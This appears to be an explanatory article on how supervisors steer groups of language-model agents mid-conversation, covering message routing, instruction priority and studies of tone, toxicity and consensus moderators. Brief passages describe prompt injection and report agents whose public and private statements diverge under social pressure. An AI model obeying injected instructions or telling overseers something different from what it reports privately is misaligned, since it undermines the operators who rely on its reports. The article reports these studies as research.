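# Steering groups of language models with instructions given during their conversation

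## How does an instruction enter a conversation among language models?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Several models can hold a conversation if other software passes what each one writes to the rest. Researchers have models debate a question in the hope of a better answer, programmers set teams of them to work on the same code, and the AI Village, a public experiment, gives groups of them goals to pursue while people watch. The person in charge may want to change such a conversation after it has begun, for example because the models' replies no longer take the budget into account or because two models keep repeating themselves. That person can then add an instruction in plain words. The software that passes the messages determines which models receive the instruction and influences how strongly it affects their replies.

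An *agent* is one language model that software gives a role and calls repeatedly to speak or act. *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) defines agents in nearly the same way, as "prompted instances of an LLM [large language model] that discuss a task". Becker's three agents were all instances of the same model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and differed only in the role that the software wrote into their input and, in some set-ups, in the messages they received. A *group* is two or more agents whose messages become part of one another's input.

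An agent's *context* is all the text the model receives for one reply. The *transcript* is the record of messages so far, and the software puts all or part of it into each agent's context. The *system prompt* holds instructions from the operator, whoever runs the application. It normally comes before the conversation and takes priority over users' messages. A *moderator* is a person or model that speaks in the conversation to guide it without arguing a side. A *supervisor* is a person or program that has authority over the agents and can act without appearing in the transcript.

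### What the software does at each turn

Between two replies a model retains nothing of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which software reaches the company's Claude models, that interface is stateless by default: the software sends the full history with every request. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a few minutes, so that the software sends only what is new.) One turn in a group then goes roughly like this:

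1. The software picks the agent that speaks next.
2. It starts that agent's input with the system prompt, which gives the role and any standing rules.
3. It adds the task and the transcript, or as much of the transcript as this agent may see.
4. It adds any new message for this agent and usually a closing request, such as "reply to the others".
5. It sends the whole text to the model and receives a reply.
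6. It stores the reply, copies it into the input of every agent entitled to see it, and returns to step 1.

Becker's template combines steps 2 to 4 in a single text. The text opens with a statement that the agent is taking part in a discussion, then gives the task, the agent's role, the latest draft solution and the discussion so far, and ends with a request to agree with the draft or improve it.

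Chat models expect a list of messages, each tagged with a role: *system* for the operator, *user* for the person asking, and *assistant* for the model's own replies. This format suits one person talking with one assistant, but it has no role for a second agent. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) describes three workarounds. The software can present the other agent's words as user messages, so that a remark by agent A is an assistant message in A's context and a user message in B's. It can put the whole dialogue into one user message, formatted as a transcript. Or it can explain in the system prompt that the user will relay messages from another agent, and add a prefix to those messages. The paper also notes that some popular interfaces accepted only one system message, either at the very start or outside the message list, which often made it impossible for a third party to add a system message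 partway through the conversation.

Delivery also takes time. In the experiments of *Mind Viruses* (2026), the software puts incoming messages in an agent's user prompt at the start of its turn, under the sender's name. In one variant, the agent receives only a notice that a message has arrived and must call a tool to read it. Until it does, the message's content is outside its context and cannot affect it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes organisations of agents in which a private message never interrupts a recipient in the middle of its work. The message waits at most until the next turn boundary, but if a supervisor writes "don't delete that file" to a busy agent, the agent may delete the file before it sees the message.

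*Multi-agent debate*, in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reply over several rounds, shows the mechanism in a simple form. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had each agent first answer alone. Without changing the model, their software then pasted the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and asked for an updated response. In one of their examples, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent answers 225, and the second answers 595, which is correct. Given both solutions, the first agent gets the rubies right but miscounts the emeralds and arrives at 560. In the next round, both answer 595.

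*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) writes one such step as a formula:

$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P_{\text{debate}}(q,\ o_i^t,\ g_i^{t-1})\big)$$

In each round, each agent's language model samples an answer to a debate prompt. The prompt contains the question, the other agents' answers from the previous round, and the agent's own previous answer. After the last round, a majority vote decides the group's answer.

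An instruction added midway can affect an agent's replies only through one of these terms. Someone can change the wording of the prompt, add a message to those from other agents, or rewrite the agent's own earlier answer. An instruction added only to agent B's prompt can still affect agent A, because it can change B's reply, which enters A's context one step later.

Who receives whose messages matters a good deal, even when nobody is steering. Becker compared two arrangements with the same speaking order, both fixed before the discussion began. In one, every agent sees every message. In the other, only the next speaker does. Averaged over six kinds of task, the agents needed 4.79 messages to reach agreement in the first arrangement and 7.00 in the second, with similar task scores. *CalBench* (2026), in which agents schedule meetings, compares private messages with a channel for the meeting's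 participants and a channel for all agents. An agent outside the meeting becomes active only when it receives a private message or a message in the all-agent channel, so the choice of channel determines who speaks as well as who reads.

### One sentence by four routes

Suppose three agents advise a town on whether to build a bridge or run a ferry. They speak in the order A, B, C, and the software copies everything they say to all three. After one round, A and C favour the bridge, B is undecided, and none of them has mentioned money. The person in charge wants to add one sentence, "Consider the cost," before the second round.

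| Route | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Who seems to have said it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to all | has the sentence | has the sentence | has the sentence | the moderator |
| Sent privately to B | has only what B says afterwards | has the sentence | has only what B says afterwards | the supervisor, to B alone |
| Added to B's system prompt | has only what B says afterwards | has the sentence, ahead of the whole conversation | has only what B says afterwards | the operator, from the start |
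| Written into A's first message, in all copies | has it as its own earlier words | has it as A's words | has it as A's words | agent A |

The simplest method is to send the instruction to every agent. The software appends it to the shared transcript under a label such as "Moderator", and each agent receives it at its next turn. The instruction stays in the transcript, so agent C can later write "the moderator asked about cost, and A has not answered".

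Some systems have no single action for sending an instruction to every model. The programming tool Claude Code can run a team of agents, and Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that each member has its own context and does not receive the lead agent's history. A person can open any member's session and type to it directly. To reach every member, an agent must send each one a separate message. Each member then has the instruction, but it has no sign that the others received it unless the sender includes that in the message.

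If the sentence goes privately to B, it can affect A and C only if B acts on it. Suppose B writes that the ferry would cost a third as much. C receives this message in the same round, but A, which had its turn before B, receives it only in round three. Both then have a cost argument but no indication that anybody asked for it.

Other agents may still be able to read a private instruction. In *Avalon-M1*, any agent can search and read the full past and present context of any other agent in its organisation, which would include any instructions a supervisor sent it privately.

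An instruction also loses authority when it is relayed. When one Claude Code agent passes a message to another, the software labels it as coming from another Claude session, not from the user, so the recipient cannot treat a relayed approval as the user's own. When a team member needs permission for an action, the request appears in the lead agent's session, where the user has to approve it.

The operator could instead add the sentence to B's system prompt. Each agent has its own system prompt, so this changes nothing in the contexts of A and C unless the operator adds the sentence to theirs too. Either way, the sentence now comes before the first message, as though it had applied from the start, and B's first contribution, in which B didn't mention cost, looks like a failure to follow it. The system prompt is therefore poorly suited to an instruction that starts to apply only in round two.

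Editing an earlier message is the least visible route. Anthropic's interface permits it, since Anthropic states that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves. The operator could make A's first message end with "we should consider the cost". B and C would read this as A's opinion, and A would find it among its own past replies. But each model's context has its own copy of the message, so if the operator edits only B's copy, B will respond to a remark that A has no record of making. Any replies B and C gave to the original message also stay unchanged, and may not fit the edited one.

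### Which instruction wins

"Consider the cost" doesn't contradict anything in the example, but it would have conflicted with a system prompt telling A to defend the bridge at any cost. Developers train models to follow an order of authority when instructions conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) calls an instruction's level of authority its privilege, and bases it on how much the system or its designer trusts the source. In the common scheme, system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank the output of tools. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise gives every instruction an authority level and says the model should favour the higher one in a conflict.

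Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* gives the current rules for adding instructions partway through a conversation with Claude. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, accept a message with the system role inside the conversation. This feature exists partly to save money. Anthropic's servers can cache the processed beginning of a conversation and reuse it as long as it stays byte-for-byte identical. Changing the system prompt, which is near the start, forces the servers to reprocess everything after it, but adding a message at the end leaves the cache usable.

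A system message with text in it cannot come first in the list of messages. It must directly follow either a user message, which can be one that delivers tool results, or an assistant message that ends in the result of a tool that Anthropic runs. It must be either last in the list or followed by the model's reply, and it cannot come between a tool call and its result. Software that breaks these rules gets an error. In a group where the software relays the other agents' words as user messages, the natural place for the system message is right after the latest of those messages, just before the agent replies.

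When instructions conflict, a later system message overrides an earlier one, so a system message added midway overrides the original system prompt for the turns that follow. All system messages override user messages. If agent A's messages are relayed to agent B in the user role, A's arguments therefore have the authority of a user, and the supervisor's added system message ranks above them.

A supervisor may not be able to make B disregard what it has heard, because Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, including those in system messages. An order such as "ignore what the user said" is therefore less effective than a statement of what has changed. Anthropic recommends reporting a fact, such as the arrival of new input or the remaining budget, and letting the model act on it. In the town's case, "the council has capped spending at two million"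 should work better than "ignore A's case for the bridge", at least if B received A's words as the user's. Anthropic's advice concerns conversations with a human user, so applying it to a group of agents is an inference.

Anthropic trained two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, to resist malicious instructions in tool results. As a side effect, they may distrust a system message that comes directly after a tool result and fail to act on it. If a user types something while one of these models is working, Anthropic advises developers to put the user's words in the same user message as the tool results, after the last result. Reminders from the software itself should go in a separate system message after that. This matters most when a group is working on a task, because its members then spend much of their time reading tool results.

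The software can also limit an instruction to a single turn. It marks the system message so that its text drops out of the model's input once there is a later user message or tool result. For lasting changes, Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* gives a worked example of a mode that can be switched on and off during a conversation. The software leaves the original system prompt unchanged and adds a full notice after the user's message when the mode goes on. It repeats a one-line reminder after ten further user turns, and when the mode goes off, it adds a notice that the normal rules apply again.

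Claude follows system messages as instructions from the operator, so Anthropic warns developers never to paste web pages, retrieved documents or raw tool output into them. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material that the agents will read. Legitimate steering comes from someone with authority over the agents, through a channel meant for it.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured how closely 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families follow rules about which instructions should take priority. The researchers gave each model a small task with two or more incompatible instructions, such as different ways of capitalising a field name. They kept the wording fixed, varied how each instruction arrived, and used a program to score which one the model followed.

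The results do not fit a simple ranking. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, that share dropped by 20 to 61 percentage points, and in most cases the models followed the later message. When an operator's policy at the start conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model mostly followed the later lines, while the gpt-oss models, when they acted at all, mostly followed the policy. In tasks about choosing a tool or a place to write a file, every model tested followed the policy less often when it was in the real system role than when it was labelled text in a user message. At most 2.92 percent of the replies to two-way conflicts pointed out the conflict or hedged.

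Laddha and colleagues tested single replies by single agents and included no Claude model, so their results neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's rules. The results are relevant to the transcript-style relay, in which software puts the entire discussion into one user message and adds the supervisor's instruction at the end. When two conflicting instructions shared a message in these tests, models tended not to follow the last one. A separate message would probably work better for the supervisor, though the tests used two short lines, which are very different from a real transcript.

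### Fixed at the start or given midway, and compared with what?

Studies of steering differ in when the agents receive the instruction. An experimenter can fix it before the first message, as Becker did with the agents' expert roles, or add it once the agents have begun to talk. An instruction added midway has to overcome the answer that each agent has already given and still has in its context, while one fixed at the start does not. A large effect from an instruction fixed at the start is therefore weak evidence about the effect of one added midway.

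Some instructions fall between fixed and midway ones. Du and colleagues asked agents for an updated response in every round, but they wrote the request in advance and did not adapt it to anything the agents said. They tried two wordings, one that asked for an answer "based off" the others' opinions and one that offered those opinions as additional advice. Prompts that made agents more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. Although the request was timed like a midway instruction, these results are evidence about fixed instructions, because nobody intervened in a conversation already under way.

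To tell whether an instruction changed a conversation, an experimenter needs a *control run*, which is the same conversation without the instruction. Suppose the town's supervisor adds "consider the cost" and all three agents discuss money in round two. They might have done so anyway, since cost is a normal thing to raise about a bridge. A stateless interface makes it easy to create a control run for an instruction given midway. The experimenter copies the transcript as it stood after round one and continues it twice, once with the sentence and once without, so the two runs are identical up to the point of intervention. A stricter version puts a neutral sentence such as "please continue" into the control run, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being interrupted.

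When Du and colleagues tested debate on arithmetic, a single agent got 67.0 percent right and a debate among three agents got 81.8 percent. The gain could have come from making three attempts instead of one, so they also tested two methods without any exchange between agents. Taking the majority answer from several agents working separately scored 69.0 percent, and having a single agent review its own work scored 72.1 percent. Neither the extra agents nor the self-review accounts for most of the gain, so the exchange of answers is the likely cause.

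As another control, Laddha and colleagues also gave the model each instruction on its own. If a model cannot follow an instruction even then, its failure to follow it in a conflict is not evidence about priority. The same check is useful in a group. If B never mentions cost when "consider the cost" is its only instruction, there is little point in asking whether A's rhetoric made B ignore that instruction.

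One control run is rarely enough because a model samples its words partly at random, so two runs with identical input can diverge within a few messages.

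## Do instructions about tone change what the agents conclude?

Telling agents to be friendly or hostile changes how often they say they agree with one another. In the most detailed experiment on the subject, it had much less effect on their *positions*, meaning the answers they gave to the question itself. An agent can praise another agent's argument without changing its own answer, or attack the argument while giving the same answer.

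In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of three agents discuss 50 multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from cross-national opinion surveys. One question is whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some committees consisted of three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Others combined three models from one family (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol) or from different developers (Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling). The members debated in pairs for four turns and in threes for five.

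Each agent first answered alone, choosing an option and writing a paragraph defending it. At each later turn, one agent replied to one message from another agent. In the same output, it rated its agreement with that message on a four-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and restated its own option and reasons. The software sent the other agents only the reply.

The software also gave the speaking agent a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction for that turn only. The agents received these instructions during the conversation, but Qian set the schedule beforehand, as Du and colleagues did with their request.

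The labels "friendly" and "hostile" are a little misleading, because Qian varied how readily an agent should agree, and neither instruction mentions politeness. The friendly agent is told to look for common ground and "concede points readily when the other side has merit". The hostile agent is told to search for weaknesses, to attack even the best version of the opposing view, and to treat premature consensus as a failure. A change in reported agreement is therefore partly just a sign that the agents followed the instruction, so measurements of things the instruction didn't cover are more interesting.

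### Five measurements of the same debates

Reported agreement moved a great deal.

| Committee | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| Two members, same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% |
| Two members, mixed families | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% |
| Three members, same model | 96.3% | 92.4% | 14.0% |
| Three members, same family | 83.6% | 76.3% | 15.2% |
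| Three members, mixed families | 70.7% | 64.7% | 9.5% |

*Share of replies in which the agent reported strong agreement with the message it was answering.*

Compared with no tone instruction, the hostile instruction lowered the agreement that agents reported by 50 to 78 percentage points, while the friendly one raised it by only 4 to 11. The friendly instruction had little room to raise agreement because these models already agree with most of what the other agents write.

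Hostile instructions rarely led agents to disagree strongly. Agents chose "strongly disagree" in 9 of 7,797 replies. In same-model pairs under a hostile instruction, agents reported "leaning agree" in 71.3 percent of replies and "leaning disagree" in 12.0 percent. In mixed-family pairs, the shares were 46.0 and 43.7 percent.

An agent might change its label but write much the same reply, so Qian had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge agreement from the text. Gemini saw the reply and the message it answered, but not the agent's label or the tone instruction. Its rating matched the agent's own in 81.8 to 92.2 percent of replies, depending on the committee. The change therefore appears in the text as well as in the labels, though it is somewhat larger in the labels. Gemini rated about a quarter of the "leaning agree" replies in two-member debates as strong agreement, and most of those labels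 came from hostile turns. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating as Gemini on 44 of 50 sampled replies, and a human reader did on 43.

Agents' positions moved much less than their expressed agreement. In the two-member debates, agents changed their chosen option in 4.1 percent of sampled turns when both used the same model, 5.2 percent when their models came from the same family, and 4.8 percent when the families were mixed. Qian sorts these switches by agreement label, not by tone, so friendly and hostile turns can't be compared directly. But each tone applied to about a third of the turns, so even if every switch had happened under one tone, the rate for that tone would have been at most about 16 percent. By comparison, strong agreement differed by more than 60 points between friendly and hostile turns.

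The switches that did occur cluster in turns where a colleague's message leaned towards disagreement and the agent then reported *strong agreement* with it. The agent changed its option in all 16 such turns in same-model pairs, all 19 in same-family pairs and 11 of 20 in mixed pairs. When the agent leaned towards disagreement in return, it switched in at most 3.1 percent of turns.

The pattern makes sense because the label describes agreement with the colleague's last message, not with the survey question. In a two-member debate, that message is always a response to the agent's own previous statement, so a colleague that leans towards disagreement has just objected to the agent's position. An agent that strongly agrees with the objection has conceded, while an agent that strongly agrees with a colleague that already shares its view does not have to change its position.

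In one such exchange, the question was whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Terra had chosen "not a moral issue", reasoning that an orientation is not something to approve or condemn. Inkling objected that this option could seem evasive in a survey, and that "morally acceptable" rejects condemnation more directly. Terra called the point persuasive and switched to "morally acceptable". They had disagreed only about how people ordinarily read the question, not about the ethics.

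These concessions make up a large part of all the switching, including 16 of roughly 27 switches in same-model pairs. They don't show that getting an agent to express agreement would change its answer, because the agent produced the label and the new option together, and Qian assigned neither.

An agent could also become less sure of an answer without abandoning it. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, so an experimenter can ask it to answer with a single letter and read the probability of each option. Qian did this for Qwen and Inkling, with the tone instruction removed and the models' reasoning switched off. Between one turn and the next, the probability of the option an agent already held rose from 92.1 to 95.5 percent for Qwen and from 96.3 to 96.9 percent for Inkling. After an objection from a colleague, it rose by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen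 and fell by 1.3 for Inkling.

A far larger change came at the start, when the agent's own answer entered its context. Qwen's probability for its chosen option then rose from 45.9 to 93.0 percent, and Inkling's from 77.7 to 98.7 percent. Qian attributes this to the agent having stated an answer, not to the debate. The size of the jump shows how much an instruction given midway has to overcome.

The other probability test concerned the agent's reasons. Qian showed each model the paragraph it had written earlier and had it rate its agreement with that paragraph from 1 to 7. The model did so once after the colleague's real argument and once after filler of about the same length, a sentence about a moderator noting the time, repeated. With $p(k)$ as the probability of rating $k$, the effect of the argument is

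$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{argument}} - \mu_{\text{filler}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_{k=1}^{7} k\,p(k)$$

When the colleague and the agent both leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating of its own earlier case was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. It kept its option but went from completely to mostly agreeing with its case for it. Inkling's average rating barely changed, from 6.97 to 6.84.

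Finally, Qian compared each agent's initial option with the one it held at its final turn. They matched in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons. Terra changed its option most often, ending on a different one 12.4 percent of the time in the same-family pairs. Three-member debates produced no more change than two-member ones, although they were longer and exposed each agent to two colleagues.

Qian also ran a test with a proper control, in which an instruction to one agent made the other disagree much more often but barely affected which option it chose. At 300 points in the mixed-family pairs' debates, the software privately instructed one agent to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. Qian then compared the other agent's next reply with its reply in the original debate. The share of replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7 to 76.0 percent, and strong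 agreement fell from 50.0 to 6.3 percent. Recipients changed their option in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent without the intervention.

### What questions without right answers can show

Opinion questions are good for detecting whether discussion changes agents' positions. On a factual question, agents may converge because one of them is right and the others can check its reasoning. An opinion question has no answer to check, so a change of position has to come from the exchange itself or from chance. But this also means that a switch is neither a correction nor a mistake, so a supervisor can't learn from Qian's results whether a friendly or a hostile group reaches better conclusions.

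Another explanation for the low rates of switching is that many agents already agreed with each other. On the university question, Terra and Inkling both began by completely disagreeing with the statement, then spent hostile turns refining each other's reasons. Qian concludes from this that agents with the same prompt and much the same knowledge seldom raise a consideration the others lack, so designers should give them different information or tools, though Qian did not test that advice. The prompt's instruction not to change position merely because the software asked agents to report it may also have contributed.

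Agents are much less steady in other conditions. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five GPT-4o agents on factual multiple-choice questions about which the agents had disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the other agents' answers, the agents changed 37 percent of their own. Of the answers they kept, 29.3 percent changed to another agent's answer once they were shown the others' choices. The rate of change without seeing other answers ranged from 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus, so Qian's figures can't be assumed to hold for other models and questions. Hao and colleagues did not vary tone, but their baseline matters for studies that do, because some agents will change an answer just because they are asked again.

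Standing instructions to be agreeable modestly reduce accuracy on questions with right answers. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for eight levels of agreeableness, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony ahead of accuracy. They tried every combination of levels among the debaters. The largest gap in accuracy between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 percentage points, and the worst combinations typically consisted entirely of very agreeable debaters. The debaters had these instructions from the first message.

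### Debates with one abusive agent

Two simulations by researchers in Nuremberg come closer to testing tone in the everyday sense. In *The High Cost of Incivility*, Mangold (2025) set up debates between two agents on 64 propositions, such as a ban on gambling or a lower voting age. The software gave each agent a persona, a side to defend and a "persuadability" of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On each turn, an agent could offer a new argument or reply only "convinced". The debate ended when an agent replied "convinced" or when a third model, acting as moderator, judged that the two agreed.

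To make an agent toxic, Mangold added an instruction to the prompt of one randomly chosen debater for the whole debate. The opponent kept the ordinary prompt. At the mild level, the agent was told to be sarcastic and smug, at the moderate level to dismiss the other's arguments as idiotic, and at the heavy level to insult its opponent and show contempt. The evidence is therefore about instructions fixed at the start of a debate.

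In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) repeated the experiment with two more models and up to 1,000 debates per condition, and also recorded who won. If both agents were civil and nothing else favoured either side, each side would win half the time.

| Model | Civil | Mild | Moderate | Heavy | Toxic agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 9.45 | 11.48 | 11.82 | too few debates | 60–61% |
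| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 7.69 | 10.91 | 12.53 | 13.37 | 61–64% |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 8.28 | 15.12 | 13.12 | 20.11 | 74–75% |

*Average number of arguments before the debate ended, by level of toxicity, and the toxic agent's share of wins.*

Toxic debates lasted longer than civil ones with every model. The increase reached 143 percent for Mistral, 74 percent for GPT-OSS and 25 percent for Llama, which mostly refused to play the heavily toxic part. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that larger models resist incivility better. They may be right, but the three models come from different developers and differ in much besides size. Mistral's debate lengths also varied far more under heavy toxicity, with a variance of 260 against 9 in civil debates, so some very long debates may account for much of its average.

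The toxic agent also won more often than its civil opponent. Speaking first helped too, and it helped more than toxicity did with Llama and GPT-OSS, where the agent that opened won about two thirds of the debates. It is less clear whether heavier abuse works less well than mild abuse. The paper concludes that it does for GPT-OSS by comparing win rates at each level of abuse, but those rates are for the "pro" and "con" sides rather than for toxic and civil agents, and they include debates with no toxic agent.

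*Beyond Inefficiency* also claims in its introduction that toxic agents need fewer rounds to convince their opponents. This could be true even though toxic debates are longer on average. Suppose a toxic agent wins 60 percent of its debates after 8 arguments and loses the other 40 percent after 18. Its debates then average 12 arguments, well above Llama's civil average of 9.45, even though it wins quickly. But the paper publishes no figures to support the claim, since its results do not break down debate length by winner, and its conclusion mentions only longer debates and more wins.

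A simpler mechanism would produce both of the effects that the data support. An agent told to treat its opponent's arguments as idiotic is unlikely to reply "convinced". If each agent in a civil debate has a 10 percent chance of conceding in any round, the debate lasts about five rounds on average and each side wins half the time. If the toxic agent's chance falls to 5 percent and its opponent's stays at 10, the average rises to almost seven rounds and the toxic agent wins two thirds of the debates, though its opponent is no easier to persuade than before. Real debates are less regular, but the example shows that an agent can win more often without being more persuasive, because it concedes less often.

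A more direct test of rude wording supports the same conclusion. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, showed agents that opposed remote work a short post in its favour. For half of them, the post added that anyone who thinks otherwise "just isn't paying attention". On an opinion scale from −1 to +1, the plain post moved its readers 0.23 towards the sender on average, and the rude one 0.06. The share that moved towards the sender fell from 53 to 27 percent. Rudeness made the message less persuasive in this test, where each exchange was one message and one response, so the sender could not win by outlasting the other agent.

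### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Qian's committees and the Nuremberg simulations appear to disagree about whether tone changes what agents conclude, mostly because their debates had different rules. In Qian's committees, a change of tone appeared to have little effect, while in the Nuremberg simulations, agents appeared to win arguments by being abusive.

Qian's agents chose their own answers, often the same one, and stopped after four or five turns whether or not anyone had given way. The Nuremberg agents had to defend opposite sides until they reached agreement, so their win rates don't measure how often agents change their answers when they are free to keep them. Even the civil Nuremberg debates took between 7.7 and 9.5 arguments on average, so many of Qian's may have stopped before a concession was likely. The instructions also differed, because an agent has to engage with an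 argument to stress-test it but can call it idiotic without doing so.

The studies also count different things as persuasion. In the Nuremberg debates, an agent loses by saying that it is convinced or by writing something the moderator takes for agreement. Nobody then asks it separately for its own answer, whereas Qian asked for one at every turn. That answer might differ from what the agent said in the debate. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss decisions such as a colleague's promotion and give two statements at each turn, one public and one supposedly confidential. With no added social pressure, the targeted agent's two statements backed different decisions about 3 percent of the time. When the agent stood to lose something by disagreeing openly, the figure rose to roughly 40 percent, ranging from about 9 percent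 for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The confidential statement is also written for an audience, so it doesn't reveal a true belief, and the pressure in this study came from the agents' relationships, not from insults. Still, it is quite possible that some agents that said "convinced" to an abusive opponent would have given their old answer if asked in private.

Differences between the models probably matter less. Qian's agents reasoned before replying, and *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning makes agents both more persuasive and harder to persuade. But GPT-OSS reasons too, and toxic agents won about as often with it as with Llama, which doesn't reason. Still, whether an instruction about manner works at all can depend on which models are paired. In *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), pairs of models argued about the causes of climate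 change, and adding an instruction to manipulate the other agent had no consistent effect across pairings.

The results are compatible, and they suggest that tone matters most when the outcome is itself an expression of agreement. Bargaining is the clearest case. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) gave buyer and seller agents an emotion in their system prompts and had them haggle over 350 real products. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39 percent of their negotiations, buyers with no assigned emotion in 15.33 percent, and happy buyers in 28.91 percent. All the rates are low partly because half of the negotiations gave the buyer a budget below the seller's cost, so no valid deal was possible. The prompts mixed feeling with tactics, such as telling angry agents to "respond firmly", but a version that named only the emotion gave consistent results. Happy buyers' readiness to agree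 also got them worse prices, with an average discount of 10 percent on completed deals, against 17 percent for fearful buyers.

The effect of a supervisor's tone instruction therefore depends largely on how the software turns the discussion into a decision. If it polls each agent for its own answer, as Qian did, a change of tone will probably alter the transcript more than the result. If it waits for the agents to declare that they agree, a tone instruction can determine whether they reach a decision, and perhaps whose answer they adopt.

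## Can instructions steer a group towards agreement, dispute or a chosen subject?

A friendly tone makes agents say they agree more often, but a supervisor can also ask for agreement directly. It is hard to tell how much asking helps, because agents that exchange answers tend to end up agreeing anyway. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94 to 99 percent of the groups that began divided were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36 percent when agents only reflected on their answers. When two of three agents began with the same answer and the debate ended unanimously, the group chose that answer on 73 to 83 percent of questions, and it was sometimes wrong.

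Testing a consensus instruction therefore requires a control run of the same length. The instruction's effect should be easiest to detect among agents that resist agreeing.

### A moderator that looks for common ground

In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B debate 100 topics from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. Both copies played a "contrarian debater" trying to persuade, and each debate lasted five rounds. A third model moderated, either neutrally or as a "consensus builder" that prompted the debaters to find common ground. The debaters received these prompts during the conversation, but Reza chose the moderator's style beforehand.

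To measure agreement, Reza's software turned each agent's final statement into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It then computed the cosine of the angle between the two lists, $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

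| | Neutral moderator | Consensus builder |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of final stances | widely spread, with many debates between 0.3 and 0.7 | peak between 0.8 and 0.95, fewer debates below 0.7 |
| Self-reported confidence (0 to 1) | 0.782 and 0.786 | 0.785 and 0.781 |
| Self-reported dissonance (0 to 1) | 0.182 and 0.185 | 0.183 and 0.186 |

*Two contrarian agents, 100 topics, five rounds. Paired figures are for the first and second debater. Dissonance is the internal conflict an agent reports when it updates a belief.*

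The consensus builder moved final stances closer together. Reza shows the scores only as histograms, without averages, which makes the direction of the effect clear but not its size.

Statements that disagree may still have similar embeddings. For example, "the town should build the bridge" and "the town should not build the bridge" have the same subject and nearly the same words. Reza presents a debate between two other agents, about whether film critics judge by ideology, as an example of polarisation because the language became more biased. Yet the final stances scored 0.770, and Reza counts a debate as a failure to agree when the score is below 0.7. A consensus-building moderator could also raise the score without changing anyone's opinion, because if it keeps naming a possible compromise, both debaters may repeat its vocabulary in their final statements. Asking each agent to choose from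 fixed options, as Qian did, would have been a better test.

The agents' self-reports barely differ between the two moderators. Reza also concludes from this that the moderator changed the agents' environment but not their reasoning, but the figures are too weak to support that. A confidence score is text that the agent writes, and it may have little to do with how the agent arrived at its argument. In Reza's other experiment, with Llama agents, average confidence stayed between 0.849 and 0.856 across two personas and two debate lengths, so the measure may be insensitive. An agent can also report 78 percent confidence both before and after reversing its position.

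Some evidence suggests that the agents did argue differently. Under the consensus builder, the range of arguments narrowed, widened in round three and then narrowed again, while under the neutral moderator it stayed fairly steady after an initial drop. Reza acknowledges that self-reports are only a proxy for what happens inside a model.

A moderator can also write the compromise itself. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing different stakeholders debated ethical problems for three rounds with a fixed list of possible actions, and only 6 percent of debates ended in full consensus. Letting the agents propose new actions and the moderator draft a synthesis raised this to 9 percent. The moderator produced a coherent synthesis in 82 percent of debates, but the agents did not converge on it by themselves. When the moderator showed it to them, no agent rejected it outright and at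 least two thirds of them agreed in every debate. Full consensus never followed, because each agent demanded a different amendment. A concrete proposal was enough for a majority decision, then, but not for a unanimous one. (The moderator in *Meta-Moderator* (2026) has a different job, which is to decide when a debate should stop.)

### Goals written into the system prompt

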